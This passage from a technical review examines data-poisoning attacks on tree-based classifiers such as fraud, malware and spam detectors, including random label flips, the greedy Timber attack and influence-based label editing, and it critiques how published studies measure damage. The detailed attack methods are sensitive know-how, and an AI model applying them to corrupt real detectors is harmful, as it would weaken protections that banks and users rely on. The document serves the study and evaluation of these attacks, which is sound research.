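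The attack must not use the final test set. Suppose an attacker tries 200 sets of label flips, none of which changes the model's true accuracy. Each retrained model still classifies, say, 20 of 500 test rows differently from the clean model, and each change is as likely to fix an error as to cause one. If the changes are independent from model to model, the worst-looking of the 200 will make about 12 more errors than the clean model, an apparent loss of 2.4 percentage points that would vanish on new data.

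The remedy is to split the data before any poisoning into a training set to corrupt, a scoring set for the attacker, and a test set that neither the attacker nor the victim sees until the end. Formulas in papers don't always separate the scoring set from the test set. Lan and colleagues, for example, define poisoning in general as maximising the error on the test set. Their attack on overall performance picks its apps at random, so it doesn't exploit the test set, but optimising the formula directly would exaggerate the attack's measured damage.

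The test labels also need protection. If they come from the same antivirus verdicts or user reports as the training labels, some of them may also be false, and the test will then count some of the errors caused by the poisoning as correct answers.

In a targeted attack, the experimenter should fix the list of targets in advance, because dropping the hard ones after seeing the results can make almost any attack look strong. The experimenter should also keep the targets out of the training set. The clean model must classify each target correctly, or the attack gets credit for errors the model already made. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticises average success rates because some targets are much harder to attack than others.

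### Counting the budget

A percentage means little without its denominator. Take a training set of 10,000 rows, 500 of them frauds. Fifty flips are 0.5% of the set, but if they all turn frauds into legitimate payments, they remove 10% of the fraud class. Injections also enlarge the set, so they have two possible denominators:

| Attack | Corrupted rows | Share of the original 10,000 | Share after the attack |
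|---|---|---|---|
| 50 flips | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 injections | 50 | 0.5% | 0.498% (50/10,050) |
| 60 targets, 10 injections each | 600 | 6% | 5.7% |
| 2,000 injections | 2,000 | 20% | 16.7% |

The choice of denominator hardly matters for 50 injections, but it moves the figure by more than three points for 2,000.

With sixty targets, a paper can report the budget per target or in total. Ten rows per target is only 0.1% of the original set, and that figure is correct if the experiment trains a separate model for each target. An attacker who wants one model to misclassify all sixty targets needs all 600 rows, unless some rows work for several targets.

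In published results too, the share of a class that is poisoned can be much larger than the stated budget. Calzavara and colleagues set budgets of 1% to 10% of the training set and regard 10% as the upper bound for a realistic attack. Their attacker flips only positive examples, so if 20% of the training set is positive, a 10% budget flips half of the positive class. Lan and colleagues describe their budgets as percentages of the benign apps, but their 1% budget is 8 apps in a training set of 800, which is 1% of the whole set and about 2% of the benign apps. At their highest budget, nominally 20%, about 40% of the benign apps carry a false label.

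Class weighting can give poisoned rows more influence than their share of the dataset suggests. Suppose the bank gives each fraud 19 times the weight of a legitimate payment, so the two classes count equally in training. Fifty legitimate payments falsely labeled as fraud are 0.5% of the rows but carry 4.8% of the total weight.

The number of samples an attacker has to submit may also differ from the number of corrupted rows in the training set. Suciu and colleagues submitted thousands of altered apps to VirusTotal, hoping each would keep its benign label. Among those whose original was still rated benign, 89% were rated benign too. At that rate, an attacker who needs 100 such rows would have to submit about 112 altered apps.

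The attacker's budget can also build up over time if the victim retrains. If the training set always contains the latest year's data and has 10,000 rows, ten mislabelled transfers a month make up 0.1% of it after one month and 1.2% after twelve. Paladini and colleagues therefore treat the retraining schedule as part of the experiment, along with the number and size of the attacker's transfers.

### The clean baseline

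Damage is the difference in performance between the poisoned model and a clean one, so a poor clean model distorts every result. Calzavara and colleagues tuned their forests on the clean data but considered at most 15 trees. They also trained the trees without bootstrap sampling, so each tree was trained on every mislabelled row, unlike in an ordinary forest. Their results may not carry over to a forest of several hundred trees with bootstrap sampling. The baseline should use the settings the real victim would use.

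Measuring an attack's effect takes repeated runs, because the data split, the random choices in training and the selection of corrupted rows all affect the result. Lan and colleagues repeated their split ten times. On their small data set of 1,000 apps, boosted trees trained on clean data caught an average of 77.7% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. The test set held only about 100 benign apps, so a 0.1% rate allowed no false alarms, and the threshold depended on the one benign app that looked most suspicious.

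Their larger set of about 41,000 apps gave steadier results, but not steady enough to detect small effects. At the same false-alarm rate, the clean boosted trees caught 85.2% of the malware in one experiment and 88.2% in another. That 3-point gap is larger than the 1.3 points the model lost at the lowest poisoning budget. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the clean trees caught 96.5% and 96.6%, so a small effect would be easier to see.

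Pairing the clean and poisoned runs removes much of the noise from the comparison. For each split, the experimenter trains both models with the same random seed, tests them on the same rows and records the difference. An easy or difficult test set then affects both models alike. Reporting the spread of these differences, rather than just two separate averages, shows how certain the measured damage is.

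Finally, the experimenter must decide whether the victim retunes the model after the poisoning. Calzavara and colleagues keep the settings they found on clean data, which isolates the effect of the corrupted labels and fits the assumption that the attacker knows those settings. A real victim may tune again on the poisoned data. If the validation rows are also poisoned, tuning may favour deeper trees that fit the false labels. With clean validation rows, tuning may instead favour settings that resist the false labels, which is a defence, and the experimenter should report it as one.

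Bitton and colleagues describe further steps in production systems that research pipelines usually lack. These systems check new data for anomalies before training, retrain automatically, and compare each new model with the existing one on a small portion of live data before choosing which to use. An attack that visibly lowers accuracy might therefore succeed in an experiment but fail in production, because the bank would keep the old model.

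## Random label flips and unselected injections

Naive poisoning needs access to the training data but no knowledge of the model. Experimenters either flip labels at random or inject unselected records, and use the resulting damage as a baseline for judging more elaborate attacks.

### Flipping labels at random

To flip labels across the whole training set, the experimenter picks a fraction ρ of the rows, called the flip rate, uniformly at random and replaces each picked label with a wrong one. If there are more than two classes, the experimenter chooses the wrong label at random from the other classes. The features stay the same. The experimenter then retrains the model from scratch and measures its performance on the clean test set.

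Some programs draw the new label at random from all the classes, including the correct one. With seven classes, about one in seven of the selected rows keeps its true label, so a nominal flip rate of 70% corrupts only about 60% of the rows.

Per-class flipping applies the same rate within each class. In a training set of 10,000 payments with 500 frauds, flipping 10% of all labels at random changes about 50 fraud labels, give or take 6 or 7, while per-class flipping at 10% changes exactly 50 every time. The difference matters most for very small classes. In a class of 53 rows, flipping 10% of all labels changes about 5 of the class's labels, give or take 2.

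Neither version preserves the mix of labels. In the same example, a 10% rate also labels 950 legitimate payments as fraud, more than twice the 450 frauds that kept their label.

Even so, random flips leave the best possible decisions unchanged over a wide range. Let *q*(*x*) be the true probability that a row with features *x* is positive. After flipping, the probability of a positive label is

$$q'(x)=(1-\rho)\,q(x)+\rho\,(1-q(x)),$$

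which can be rearranged as

$$q'(x)-\tfrac12=(1-2\rho)\left(q(x)-\tfrac12\right).$$

At a flip rate of 20%, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.56. If ρ is below 0.5, *q′* stays on the same side of 0.5 as *q*, so a model that learned the new probabilities exactly would make the same decisions as before at a threshold of 0.5. If accuracy falls, the model has failed to learn those probabilities, either because it fits individual rows too closely or because it is too rigid to represent them.

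If a fraction ρ of the labels is flipped and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, a region that held only one of *k* classes keeps a share of 1 − ρ for that class, and each wrong class gets ρ/(*k* − 1). The true class remains the most common until ρ reaches (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 86% for seven classes and 90% for ten.

Each repeated run should draw a new set of flips. Within a run, it helps to nest the sets, so that the 10% set contains the whole 5% set. Otherwise, an unusually harmless draw at 10% can make accuracy higher there than at 5%. Reporting only the most harmful of many draws selects the flips by their effect, so the attack is no longer naive.

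### Injecting unselected records

In an unselected injection, the experimenter draws records from a pool without considering their effect on training, labels them, and adds them to the training set. The pool may hold copies of existing rows, new rows from the same source, or files left over from another attack. The description of the experiment should name the pool and state whether the labels are correct, because correctly labelled rows may do no harm.

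An injected false label does less damage than a flip because the correct labels stay in place, as in the worked leaf of 20 examples. Injection also enlarges the training set, unless the new rows replace genuine ones, in which case the model loses some genuine information. A suitable control adds or substitutes the same number of ordinary, correctly labelled rows, so that any difference between the control model and the poisoned one comes from the content of the injected rows.

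### Why an evaluation needs this baseline

Comparing an optimised attack with random label flips at the same rate shows how much of the damage comes from the optimisation. Suppose an optimised attack flips 5% of the labels and lowers a model's accuracy by six points. If random flips lower it by five points, the optimisation contributed one point and the model is fragile in general. If random flips don't lower it at all, the choice of rows accounts for all of the damage, and a defender has more reason to hide the features and the data from outsiders.

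The random attack must follow the same restrictions as the optimised one. If the optimised attack flips 50 frauds to legitimate, the random attack should flip 50 randomly chosen frauds. Fifty flips drawn from all 10,000 payments would include only two or three frauds, so much of the apparent benefit of optimisation would come from the direction of the flips.

Random flips also help catch mistakes in the experiment. With two classes and a flip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information, so a model that still classifies well must have had access to the original labels. The baseline also roughly estimates the harm from the same number of ordinary annotation errors, although real errors tend to cluster in difficult cases.

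### Two studies with opposite rankings

In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (January 2025) trained ten kinds of model to sort Windows malware into families. They used 8,054 files from seven families and no harmless files, so the models were not trained to tell malware from ordinary software. For the tree ensembles, the features were how often each processor instruction appeared in a file, with less weight on instructions common to most files. Bhargava and Stamp flipped from 10% to 100% of the labels in each class, in steps of ten percentage points.

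On clean data, the random forest and the three boosted models (XGBoost, LightGBM and the older gradient boosting machine, or GBM) all reached about 98% accuracy or more. The forest's accuracy fell almost linearly as labels were flipped, until about 60% of them were wrong. XGBoost did slightly better than the forest, and LightGBM performed almost identically to XGBoost. GBM was far more robust than XGBoost or LightGBM. A support vector machine (SVM) lost almost no accuracy until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. Bhargava and Stamp rank the forest as the least robust model. They plot these results but don't tabulate the values.

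The gap between GBM and the two newer libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM, is hard to interpret because the paper reports no hyperparameters. All three are forms of gradient boosting, but the libraries have different defaults. Scikit-learn's gradient boosting limits trees to a depth of 3, which allows at most 8 leaves. XGBoost's default depth of 6 allows up to 64 leaves, and LightGBM's default limit is 31 leaves. If the experiment used scikit-learn for GBM and left every library at its defaults, GBM had much less room to isolate mislabelled files, and the gap would mostly reflect tree size rather than other differences between the libraries. Training all three with the same depth, learning rate and number of trees would show whether the gap comes from these settings.

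The paper is also inconsistent about which labels were flipped. In the introduction they are test labels, but in the abstract and the account of the experiments they are training labels. The SVM's curve suggests they were training labels, because its accuracy had barely changed when 60% of labels were flipped. If those had been test labels, even a model that identified every file's true family would have scored 40%.

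*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, by Khan and Abusaqer (2026), reports the opposite ranking. The experiments used small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each dataset had ten classes, 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images, and each of the 784 pixels in an image was a feature. Khan and Abusaqer flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of all labels, choosing each wrong label at random. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

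| Model | MNIST: 5%, 10%, 20% flips | Fashion-MNIST: 5%, 10%, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.40, 4.15, 7.05 | 1.90, 3.20, 5.00 |
| Linear SVM | 2.75, 3.55, 4.95 | 5.15, 6.60, 6.00 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 0.55, 0.35, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 |

The forest never lost more than 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, or 15 of 2,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST it did better with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%, though the extra flips presumably didn't help. The experiment used a single random seed, and test sets of this size give each accuracy a standard error of about 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Comparing the models on the same test images reduces that uncertainty, but the forest's losses are still too small to rank against each other. Most of the linear models' losses are large enough to distinguish from noise. Khan and Abusaqer caution that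 the forest's stability here does not mean forests are robust in general.

### What could explain the difference

The results differ partly because the studies tested different ranges of flip rates. The malware study went up to 100%, and a forest that looks stable up to 20% could still fail at 50%. But both studies tested 10% and 20%, and at those rates the malware forest was already declining while the image forest was not.

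The flipping schemes probably matter less. Fashion-MNIST's classes are equal in size and MNIST's differ only moderately, so after 20% flips roughly 20% of the rows under each label are wrong. The malware families vary widely in size, from 53 files in Harebot to 4,360 in Winwebsec. If flipped labels spread evenly over the other families, a 20% rate leaves about 42 Harebot files correctly labeled and adds about 267 files from other families to the Harebot label. That could ruin the model's performance on Harebot. But the four smallest families make up only 3% of the files, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by about three points.

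Settings and data are the more likely causes. If a model copied the label of the most similar training row, its accuracy would fall in a straight line as more labels were flipped, because with 20% of labels wrong it would copy a wrong one 20% of the time. The malware forest's nearly straight curve would fit that behaviour if it were steep enough. Malware often comes in close variants. If a test file has one close variant in the training set, roughly 63% of the trees will have that variant in their random sample and will tend to copy its label, so a wrong label can win the vote. Handwritten digits rarely have such close matches, so different trees group a test digit with different training images and their errors average out. Neither study tested this explanation.

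A third study shows how much one setting can affect a model's resistance to label flips. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues flipped 5% to 25% of the labels in four two-class security data sets. One of the models was *k*-nearest neighbours, which gives an input the majority label of the *k* most similar training rows. On network traffic from the CIC-IDS-2017 set, with 25% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was 73.5% with three neighbours and 90.4% with fifteen, compared with over 99% for both versions on clean data. The leaves of a tree average over training rows in a similar way, so a forest with large leaves should resist scattered flips better than one with very small leaves.

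The forest tested by Paracha and colleagues falls between the other two. On UNSW-NB15, a set of 82,332 network records, flipping 15% of the labels lowered the forest's accuracy by 8.5% and a single decision tree's by 15.04%. On BotDroid, a much smaller set, the forest's accuracy fell by 5.2%.

The number of classes may help explain why the image forest did better at 20%, since false labels spread over ten classes mostly differ from one another. In a leaf of five examples from one class, flipping each label with 20% probability makes a wrong class the most common 5.8% of the time with two classes but only about 0.4% of the time with ten, ignoring ties. The malware study had seven classes, so this does not explain its forest's decline.

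Some experiments described as random poisoning change several things at once. *FortiNIDS* (Alajaji, 2025) altered half of the training rows of a network-attack data set with random noise, shifted features and up to 90% label flips. Its results cannot serve as a label-flip baseline, because the noise and shifts may have caused part of the damage. The reported values also vary within the paper. The forest's accuracy after poisoning falls from 96.0% to 91.7% in one passage and from 99.47% to 90.59% in another.

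### Recycled files in a malware detector

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) tested injection on LightGBM. They started with adversarial files, which were either malware altered to look harmless or harmless programs altered to look malicious. Seven generators produced these files to fool an existing detector, either a boosted-tree model or a neural network called MalConv.

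Kozák and Jureček then reused the files as training data for a new LightGBM model. The generators had optimised the files for evasion, but nobody had selected them for their effect on training. The rest of the training data and the test set of 200,000 files, half of them malware, came from EMBER, a public collection of features from Windows programs.

The first experiment used 2,000 training files and one source of adversarial files at a time. The clean model detected 62.44% of the malware at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless files. At 10% contamination, the sixteen poisoned models detected between 59.58% and 63.84%. Four had a higher detection rate than the clean model, one had the same rate, and eleven had a lower one.

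The poisoned models detected 61.6% of the malware on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That is about 0.9 points less than the clean model detected. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between the generators, but the only reported clean result could easily have been a point higher or lower with a different sample of 2,000 training files. The test set adds little error, since 100,000 malware files give a standard error of only about 0.15 points. Determining whether the poison did any harm would require training many clean and poisoned models on different samples and comparing them in pairs.

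Kozák and Jureček define contamination as a share of the whole training set, but at their 100% setting the adversarial files replace only one of the two classes, or half the set. On that scale, 10% contamination means 100 of the 2,000 files, or 5%. Because the adversarial files replace genuine ones, the training set stays the same size.

The adversarial files seem to have kept their true labels, since altered malware replaced genuine malware. Adding correctly labelled adversarial files to the training data is called adversarial training, a known defence against evasion that the paper also lists. This is another reason to expect that such files would do little damage, or that some would even help.

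A second experiment used 30,000 training files and combined the generators' output. At 10% contamination and the same 1% false-positive rate, detection was 83.88% with altered harmless programs, 86.07% with altered malware and 86.43% with a mixture. Altered harmless programs lowered detection the most at every threshold in the paper's table, by 0.96 to 2.19 points more than altered malware. This supports the paper's claim that they make more effective poison, though repeated runs would strengthen the evidence.

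Kozák and Jureček plot the clean baseline for this experiment but give no number for it in the text, so it is less clear how much detection fell from the clean level. The 62.44% figure is for the model trained on 2,000 files. Using it as the baseline here would suggest that poisoning raised detection by more than 21 points, when the obvious reason for the improvement is the larger training set.

### A proof that random noise can defeat boosting

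Boosting had a poor reputation with noisy labels long before these experiments, largely because of AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm. Its loss grows exponentially as the model becomes more confident in an answer that contradicts the label. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) compares AdaBoost with LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, as boosted-tree classifiers usually do today. If the model's score is 5 in the wrong direction, AdaBoost's loss is about 148 and the logistic loss is about 5, so a few flipped labels can dominate AdaBoost's training much more easily than LogitBoost's.

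Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a gentler loss of this type doesn't remove the problem entirely. Their theorem covers algorithms that choose weights α for a fixed, finite set of base classifiers *h* and predict the sign of

$$F(x)=\alpha_1h_1(x)+\dots+\alpha_nh_n(x).$$

With labels *y* coded as +1 and −1, the algorithm picks the weights that minimise the average of φ(*yF*(*x*)). The function φ must never rise and must be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Its slope must also be continuous and negative at zero, so the penalty for a wrong answer never levels off as the answer gets more confident. For correct answers, φ must approach zero as confidence grows. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists LogitBoost's logistic loss as one such function.

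For every such φ and every noise rate above zero and below one half, there is a data set that the algorithm classifies perfectly without noise but gets half wrong with it. The data set contains four examples in two dimensions, all positive:

- one at (1, 0);
- two at the same point, (γ, −γ);
- one at (γ, 5γ).

Here γ is a small positive number, and the two base classifiers return the first and second coordinates, respectively. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate classifies every example correctly.

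When 10% of the labels are flipped, each example has nine positive copies for every negative one. The example at (1, 0) has a large first coordinate, so a large weight on that coordinate would give its flipped copy a very high loss, and the algorithm keeps the weight small. The other examples have tiny coordinates, so the algorithm can give them confident scores only by using a large second weight. The example at (γ, 5γ) pushes that weight up more strongly than the two at (γ, −γ) push it down, so the algorithm misclassifies those two.

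With the logistic loss and γ = 0.01, the best weights are about 2.3 and 18.8. The first example scores 2.3 and the one at (γ, 5γ) scores 0.96, but the two at (γ, −γ) score −0.16, so the model classifies them as negative. It therefore misclassifies two of the four examples, although 90% of the labels at every point are correct.

Long and Servedio showed that these algorithms still fail with early stopping or a limit on the total size of the weights. This is a worst-case result. It shows that a bad data set exists for each loss and noise rate, but does not predict how often real tables resemble it. Some boosting algorithms outside the theorem can tolerate the noise. Long and Servedio point to methods that arrange the base classifiers in a branching program, where earlier answers determine which test comes next. Another option is a non-convex loss, which lets the algorithm stop trying to fit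 an example it keeps getting wrong. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental support for BrownBoost, which works this way.

Many later papers shortened the theorem to the claim that convex boosting fails under noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the model class, a weighted sum of fixed classifiers, causes the failure in this example. An earlier version of their paper, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), describes a boosting algorithm that can restrict each new classifier to one part of the input space, as a tree does when it splits a leaf. The algorithm can fail on Long and Servedio's data when it builds a weighted sum, but with decision trees and the same kind of convex loss, it learns the best possible predictions at any noise level below one half.

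The four examples show why, because a tree can put each of their three distinct points in its own leaf. In every leaf, 90% of the labels are then positive, so the model gives each point a probability of 0.9. It doesn't have to trade one point's error against another's, because changing the value in one leaf doesn't affect the others. Long and Servedio anticipated part of this argument when they explained that earlier proofs that boosting converges to the right answer assume a model flexible enough to give every example the same low confidence, so their theorem doesn't contradict those proofs.

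Gradient-boosted trees have most of that flexibility when the trees are deep enough. Trees with a single split have less, because their sum cannot represent interactions between features. This makes them more similar to the models in the theorem.

The reply doesn't guarantee that boosted trees withstand random flips in practice. Mansour and colleagues, like Long and Servedio, assume that the training data cover every possible input, so there are nine correctly labelled copies for each flipped one. In a real table, many combinations of features appear only once, and a deep tree can give a mislabelled row its own leaf. The same flexibility that helps the model in the four-point example then lets it memorise the wrong label.

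## Choosing the examples that lower overall accuracy most

Most random flips land in leaves where the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones. An attacker who can choose the rows should do better, but has to find the set whose flips lower overall accuracy most. With 1,000 training rows and a budget of 10 flips, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible sets of rows. A computer that trained and tested a billion models a second would need more than eight million years to try them all.

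### One flip at a time

Greedy search chooses the labels to flip one at a time instead of choosing the whole set at once. For each row, the attacker flips the label, retrains the model, records its accuracy and restores the label. After trying every row, the attacker keeps the flip that lowered accuracy most, then starts another round. With *n* rows and *k* flips, this requires training about *n* × *k* models. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with 5,000 rows and 500 flips, which requires up to 2.5 million models. If each model is a forest of 15 trees, that makes 37.5 million trees.

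A quicker version ends each round at the first flip that lowers accuracy at all. This is also called early stopping, but it is unrelated to ending a boosted model's training early. If the search tries a tenth of the rows on average, the number of models falls to about 250,000.

Greedy search can miss the best set of examples because accuracy changes only when a prediction changes. For example, a leaf might hold 20 positive examples that the tree can't split any further. If ties go to the positive class, the leaf still predicts positive after ten labels are flipped and predicts negative after the eleventh. Greedy search favours single flips that change a prediction, so it has no basis for starting on this leaf, however many future inputs fall there.

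When no available flip lowers accuracy, Calzavara and colleagues flip the label that raises it least, since the altered model may make better flips possible in later rounds. Every greedy attack in their comparison therefore uses its full budget.

### Retraining only part of a tree

Timber runs the same greedy search and chooses the same flips, but does each trial with less computation. Calzavara and colleagues posted it in October 2024, describing it as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees, and published it in 2025 at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure machine learning.

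The attack saves computation because one flip rarely changes the top of a tree. Suppose the first test sends 400 of 1,000 training rows to the left and 600 to the right, and the attacker flips the label of a row that goes left. If the first test is still the best split, the right sub-tree stays the same, and the attack checks the next test on the left. If that test is no longer the best, the attack rebuilds the left sub-tree from its 400 rows. Otherwise, it moves down another level, where there are fewer rows.

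To use this shortcut, Timber has to know which tests a flip can change. Information gain depends only on how many positives and negatives lie on each side of a split, so it doesn't matter which particular row changes. There are at most four cases to consider. For the split of eleven examples described earlier, which has a gain of 0.16, they are:

| Label flipped | New gain of the split |
|---|---|
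| A positive on the left | 0.05 |
| A negative on the left | 0.44 |
| A positive on the right | 0.31 |
| A negative on the right | 0.07 |

The training algorithm already counts the labels on each side of every candidate split, so it can compute these four extra numbers without going through the rows again.

The same flip also changes the gains of alternative splits. Suppose an alternative split puts three positives and one negative on its left, with a gain of 0.07. If the attacker flips a positive that is left of the current split but right of the alternative, the current split's gain falls to 0.05 and the alternative's rises to 0.15. The alternative now has the higher gain, so the node needs rebuilding. If the flipped positive is left of both splits, the alternative's gain drops almost to zero and the node keeps its current split.

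Calzavara and colleagues call a row "stable" at a node if flipping its label can't change the node's split. Timber marks the stable rows while it trains the tree. To try a flip, it follows the row down from the top and retrains from the first node where the row isn't stable. The row's score is the share of the training set in that node, which estimates how much computation the trial takes. For a forest, the attack averages the row's scores over all the trees. The early-stopping version, TES, tries the rows with the lowest scores first.

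### Results on four data sets

Calzavara and colleagues tested the attacks on random forests of 2 to 15 trees, built without bootstrap sampling. They trained the forests on 80% of each data set and tested them on the rest. The attacker had full knowledge and a budget of 1% to 10%, and could flip labels only from positive to negative. The table gives the results for the 10% budget.

| Data set | Rows | Trees | F1, clean | F1, Timber | F1, TES | Accuracy, clean to Timber |
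|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 6,598 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.96 to 0.88 |
| Wine | 6,497 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.99 to 0.86 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.94 to 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | 569 | 14 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 to 0.71 |

Timber chooses the label flips that lower accuracy most, yet on Musk2 accuracy fell by only 8 points while F1 fell by 49. Only 15% of the rows in Musk2 are positive, so a model that predicted negative for every row would be 85% accurate. The poisoned model's accuracy and F1 together imply that it detected only about a quarter of the positives.

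Searching every row usually did more damage than stopping early, but on Musk2 TES lowered F1 by 5 points more than Timber. This can happen because taking the most harmful flip in each round doesn't guarantee the most harmful set. TES also did more damage than ordinary greedy search with early stopping on three of the four data sets, and one point less on Spambase. Calzavara and colleagues think this is because rows with low scores change only small parts of the trees, so each flip adds a little separate damage.

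The run times below are for poisoning 10% of the training set with 16 threads and a limit of ten hours.

| Data set | Greedy | Timber | Greedy, early stopping | TES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast-Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

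The gain in speed depends on the shape of the trees. On Musk2 and Spambase, more than 60% of the rows had an average score below 0.5, so most trials required retraining on less than half of the data. On Wine, fewer than 30% of the rows scored that low, and Timber saved little time. On Breast-Cancer, retraining was already so fast that marking the stable rows took more time than it saved.

The comparison also included two attacks from earlier work on spam filters, which choose all their flips in one round and never train the victim's model. The entropy attack ranks training rows by an entropy-based score. The *k*-medoids attack divides the rows into two clusters, each built around a typical row, and picks flips by distance. Neither estimates how a flip would affect the model, so they fall between random flipping and optimised poisoning. Both finished within seconds but did less damage than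 the greedy attacks on every data set. On Musk2, the entropy attack did more damage than the *k*-medoids attack, lowering F1 to 0.49.

Two general-purpose defences recovered part of the damage that Timber and TES did, but on most of the data sets a substantial loss remained.

### How much the choice of rows contributed

Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips, but left them out of the published comparison because the flips performed poorly at these budgets. Without those results, it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from choosing the rows well and how much came from flipping so many labels in one class.

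The second effect could be large, because every flip falls on a positive. The published scores are possible only if the positives are the smaller class in Musk2, Wine and Spambase and the larger class in Breast-Cancer. In that case, a 10% budget flips about two thirds of the positives in Musk2, 40% in Wine, 26% in Spambase and 16% in Breast-Cancer.

Suppose an attacker flips a share *r* of the positives at random. In a region where a share *q* of the rows is positive, the share of positive labels becomes

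$$q'=(1-r)\,q.$$

If the flips on Musk2 were chosen at random from the positive class, even a region containing only positives would keep just a third of its positive labels. A model that learned these proportions exactly would classify every input as negative, for an F1 of zero. A model that copied the label of the most similar training row would still detect about a third of the positives, for an F1 of about 0.5 if it made no false positives. Timber's F1 of 0.39 lies between these values, so random flips within the positive class might have done as much harm on Musk2 as the optimised attack.

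The result on Wine is better evidence that the choice of rows matters. If 40% of the positives are flipped at random, a purely positive region keeps 60% of its positive labels. Only regions where *q* was below 0.83 change class, and these must be rare because the clean model has an F1 of 0.98. Even the model that copies the label of the most similar row would have an F1 of about 0.75 under random flipping, compared with 0.58 under Timber.

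Calzavara and colleagues don't say whether they also limited their random flips to the positive class. If they drew the flips from all the rows, a 10% budget would have changed only about 10% of the positives on Musk2, which could explain why the random flips performed poorly.

Calzavara and colleagues also don't make clear which rows they used to score each candidate flip. They describe a split into training and test rows, and mention a validation set only for tuning the defences. In the first version of the paper, they label the plots of the damage "Test set". If the same test rows also guided the search, the results overstate the damage on new data.

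Breast-Cancer would be the most exposed to this problem. It has only about 114 test rows, so each one accounts for almost a full point of accuracy, and the attack chose each of its 45 or so flips from hundreds of candidates. It also lost the most accuracy, 25 points, but a small training set is easier to damage anyway, so the size of the loss isn't enough to show that the problem occurred. Calzavara and colleagues have put their code on GitHub, so anyone who wants to reuse the figures can check.

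### Why the shortcut fails for boosted trees

Flipping a label may require rebuilding only part of one tree in a random forest, but in a boosted model, a change to one tree affects every later tree.

Timber's bookkeeping would still work within a single boosted tree, because flipping any row's label changes the sum of gradients by the same amount. Each split still has at most four possible outcomes.

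The difficulty starts with the second tree. In the clean leaf of 20 positives, one flip lowers the leaf's value from 1.67 to 1.5. At a learning rate of 0.3, this lowers the predicted probability for all 20 rows from 0.622 to 0.611. All 20 then enter the second tree with different gradients, and that tree may scatter them over several leaves among hundreds of other rows. Rows marked as stable in the second tree, or in any later tree, may therefore no longer be stable. Calzavara and colleagues leave an extension to boosted trees for future work.

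An attacker could still retrain the whole model for every trial. Brophy and colleagues removed each training row of Spambase in turn and retrained a boosted model each time, which took about 51 minutes in total without parallel processing, averaged over four boosting libraries. A round of greedy flipping needs about the same number of models, so flipping 10% of the roughly 3,680 training labels, one per round, would take about 13 days. Spread evenly over 16 threads, the work would take less than a day. Brute force is therefore possible on small tables, but the time needed rises steeply with the number of rows.

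### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence estimation is a cheaper way to rank the rows. The influence of a training row *i* on an input *e* is the amount by which the loss on *e* would rise if the row were missing:

$$I(i,e)=\ell_e(\text{trained without } i)-\ell_e(\text{trained on all rows}).$$

A row with positive influence helps the model on that input. Computing this exactly means retraining once for every row, which is called leave-one-out. BoostIn approximates the influence with the splits held fixed:

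$$I(i,e)\approx-\eta\sum_{t} g_{e,t}\,\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial\omega_i}.$$

The sum covers only the trees in which *i* and *e* share a leaf. η is the learning rate, *g<sub>e,t</sub>* is the gradient of the loss on *e* after tree *t*, and the last factor is the leaf derivative given earlier.

A new positive input that lands in the earlier leaf of 20 positives, 4 of them with flipped labels, has a probability of 0.574 and a gradient of −0.426 after the first tree. A correctly labelled row has a derivative of 0.042, so its influence through this tree is 0.426 × 0.3 × 0.042, or about 0.005. A mislabelled row has a derivative of −0.125 and an influence of about −0.016.

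Brophy and colleagues estimate the effect of a flip by treating it as removing the row and adding a copy with the new label. In the clean leaf of 20, the original row has a derivative of 0.014 and the relabelled copy has one of −0.153. The row's own gradient cancels out, so the difference is −0.167, the same one sixth by which a flip lowers that leaf's value. The estimated harm of a flip therefore depends on which leaves the row shares with the input and the weight of those leaves. It is greatest for rows that share many small leaves with the input.

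BoostIn is fast because it needs only one trained model. On Spambase, scoring all the training rows for one input took about half a second, compared with 51 minutes for leave-one-out, which retrains the model from scratch for each row. An older method called LeafInfluence, which also tracks how each change spreads to later trees, took 1 hour 45 minutes.

### Editing labels to change one prediction

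In two experiments, Brophy and colleagues changed the labels of influential rows and then retrained the model. They used 22 data sets, 14 for classification and 8 for predicting a number, and four boosting libraries: LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and scikit-learn.

The first experiment targeted single predictions. For each of 100 random test inputs, the researchers ranked the training rows by their estimated influence on that input, changed between 0.1% and 2% of the training labels, and measured how much the loss on the input rose. In two-class data, the new label was always the opposite of the class the model had predicted for the input.

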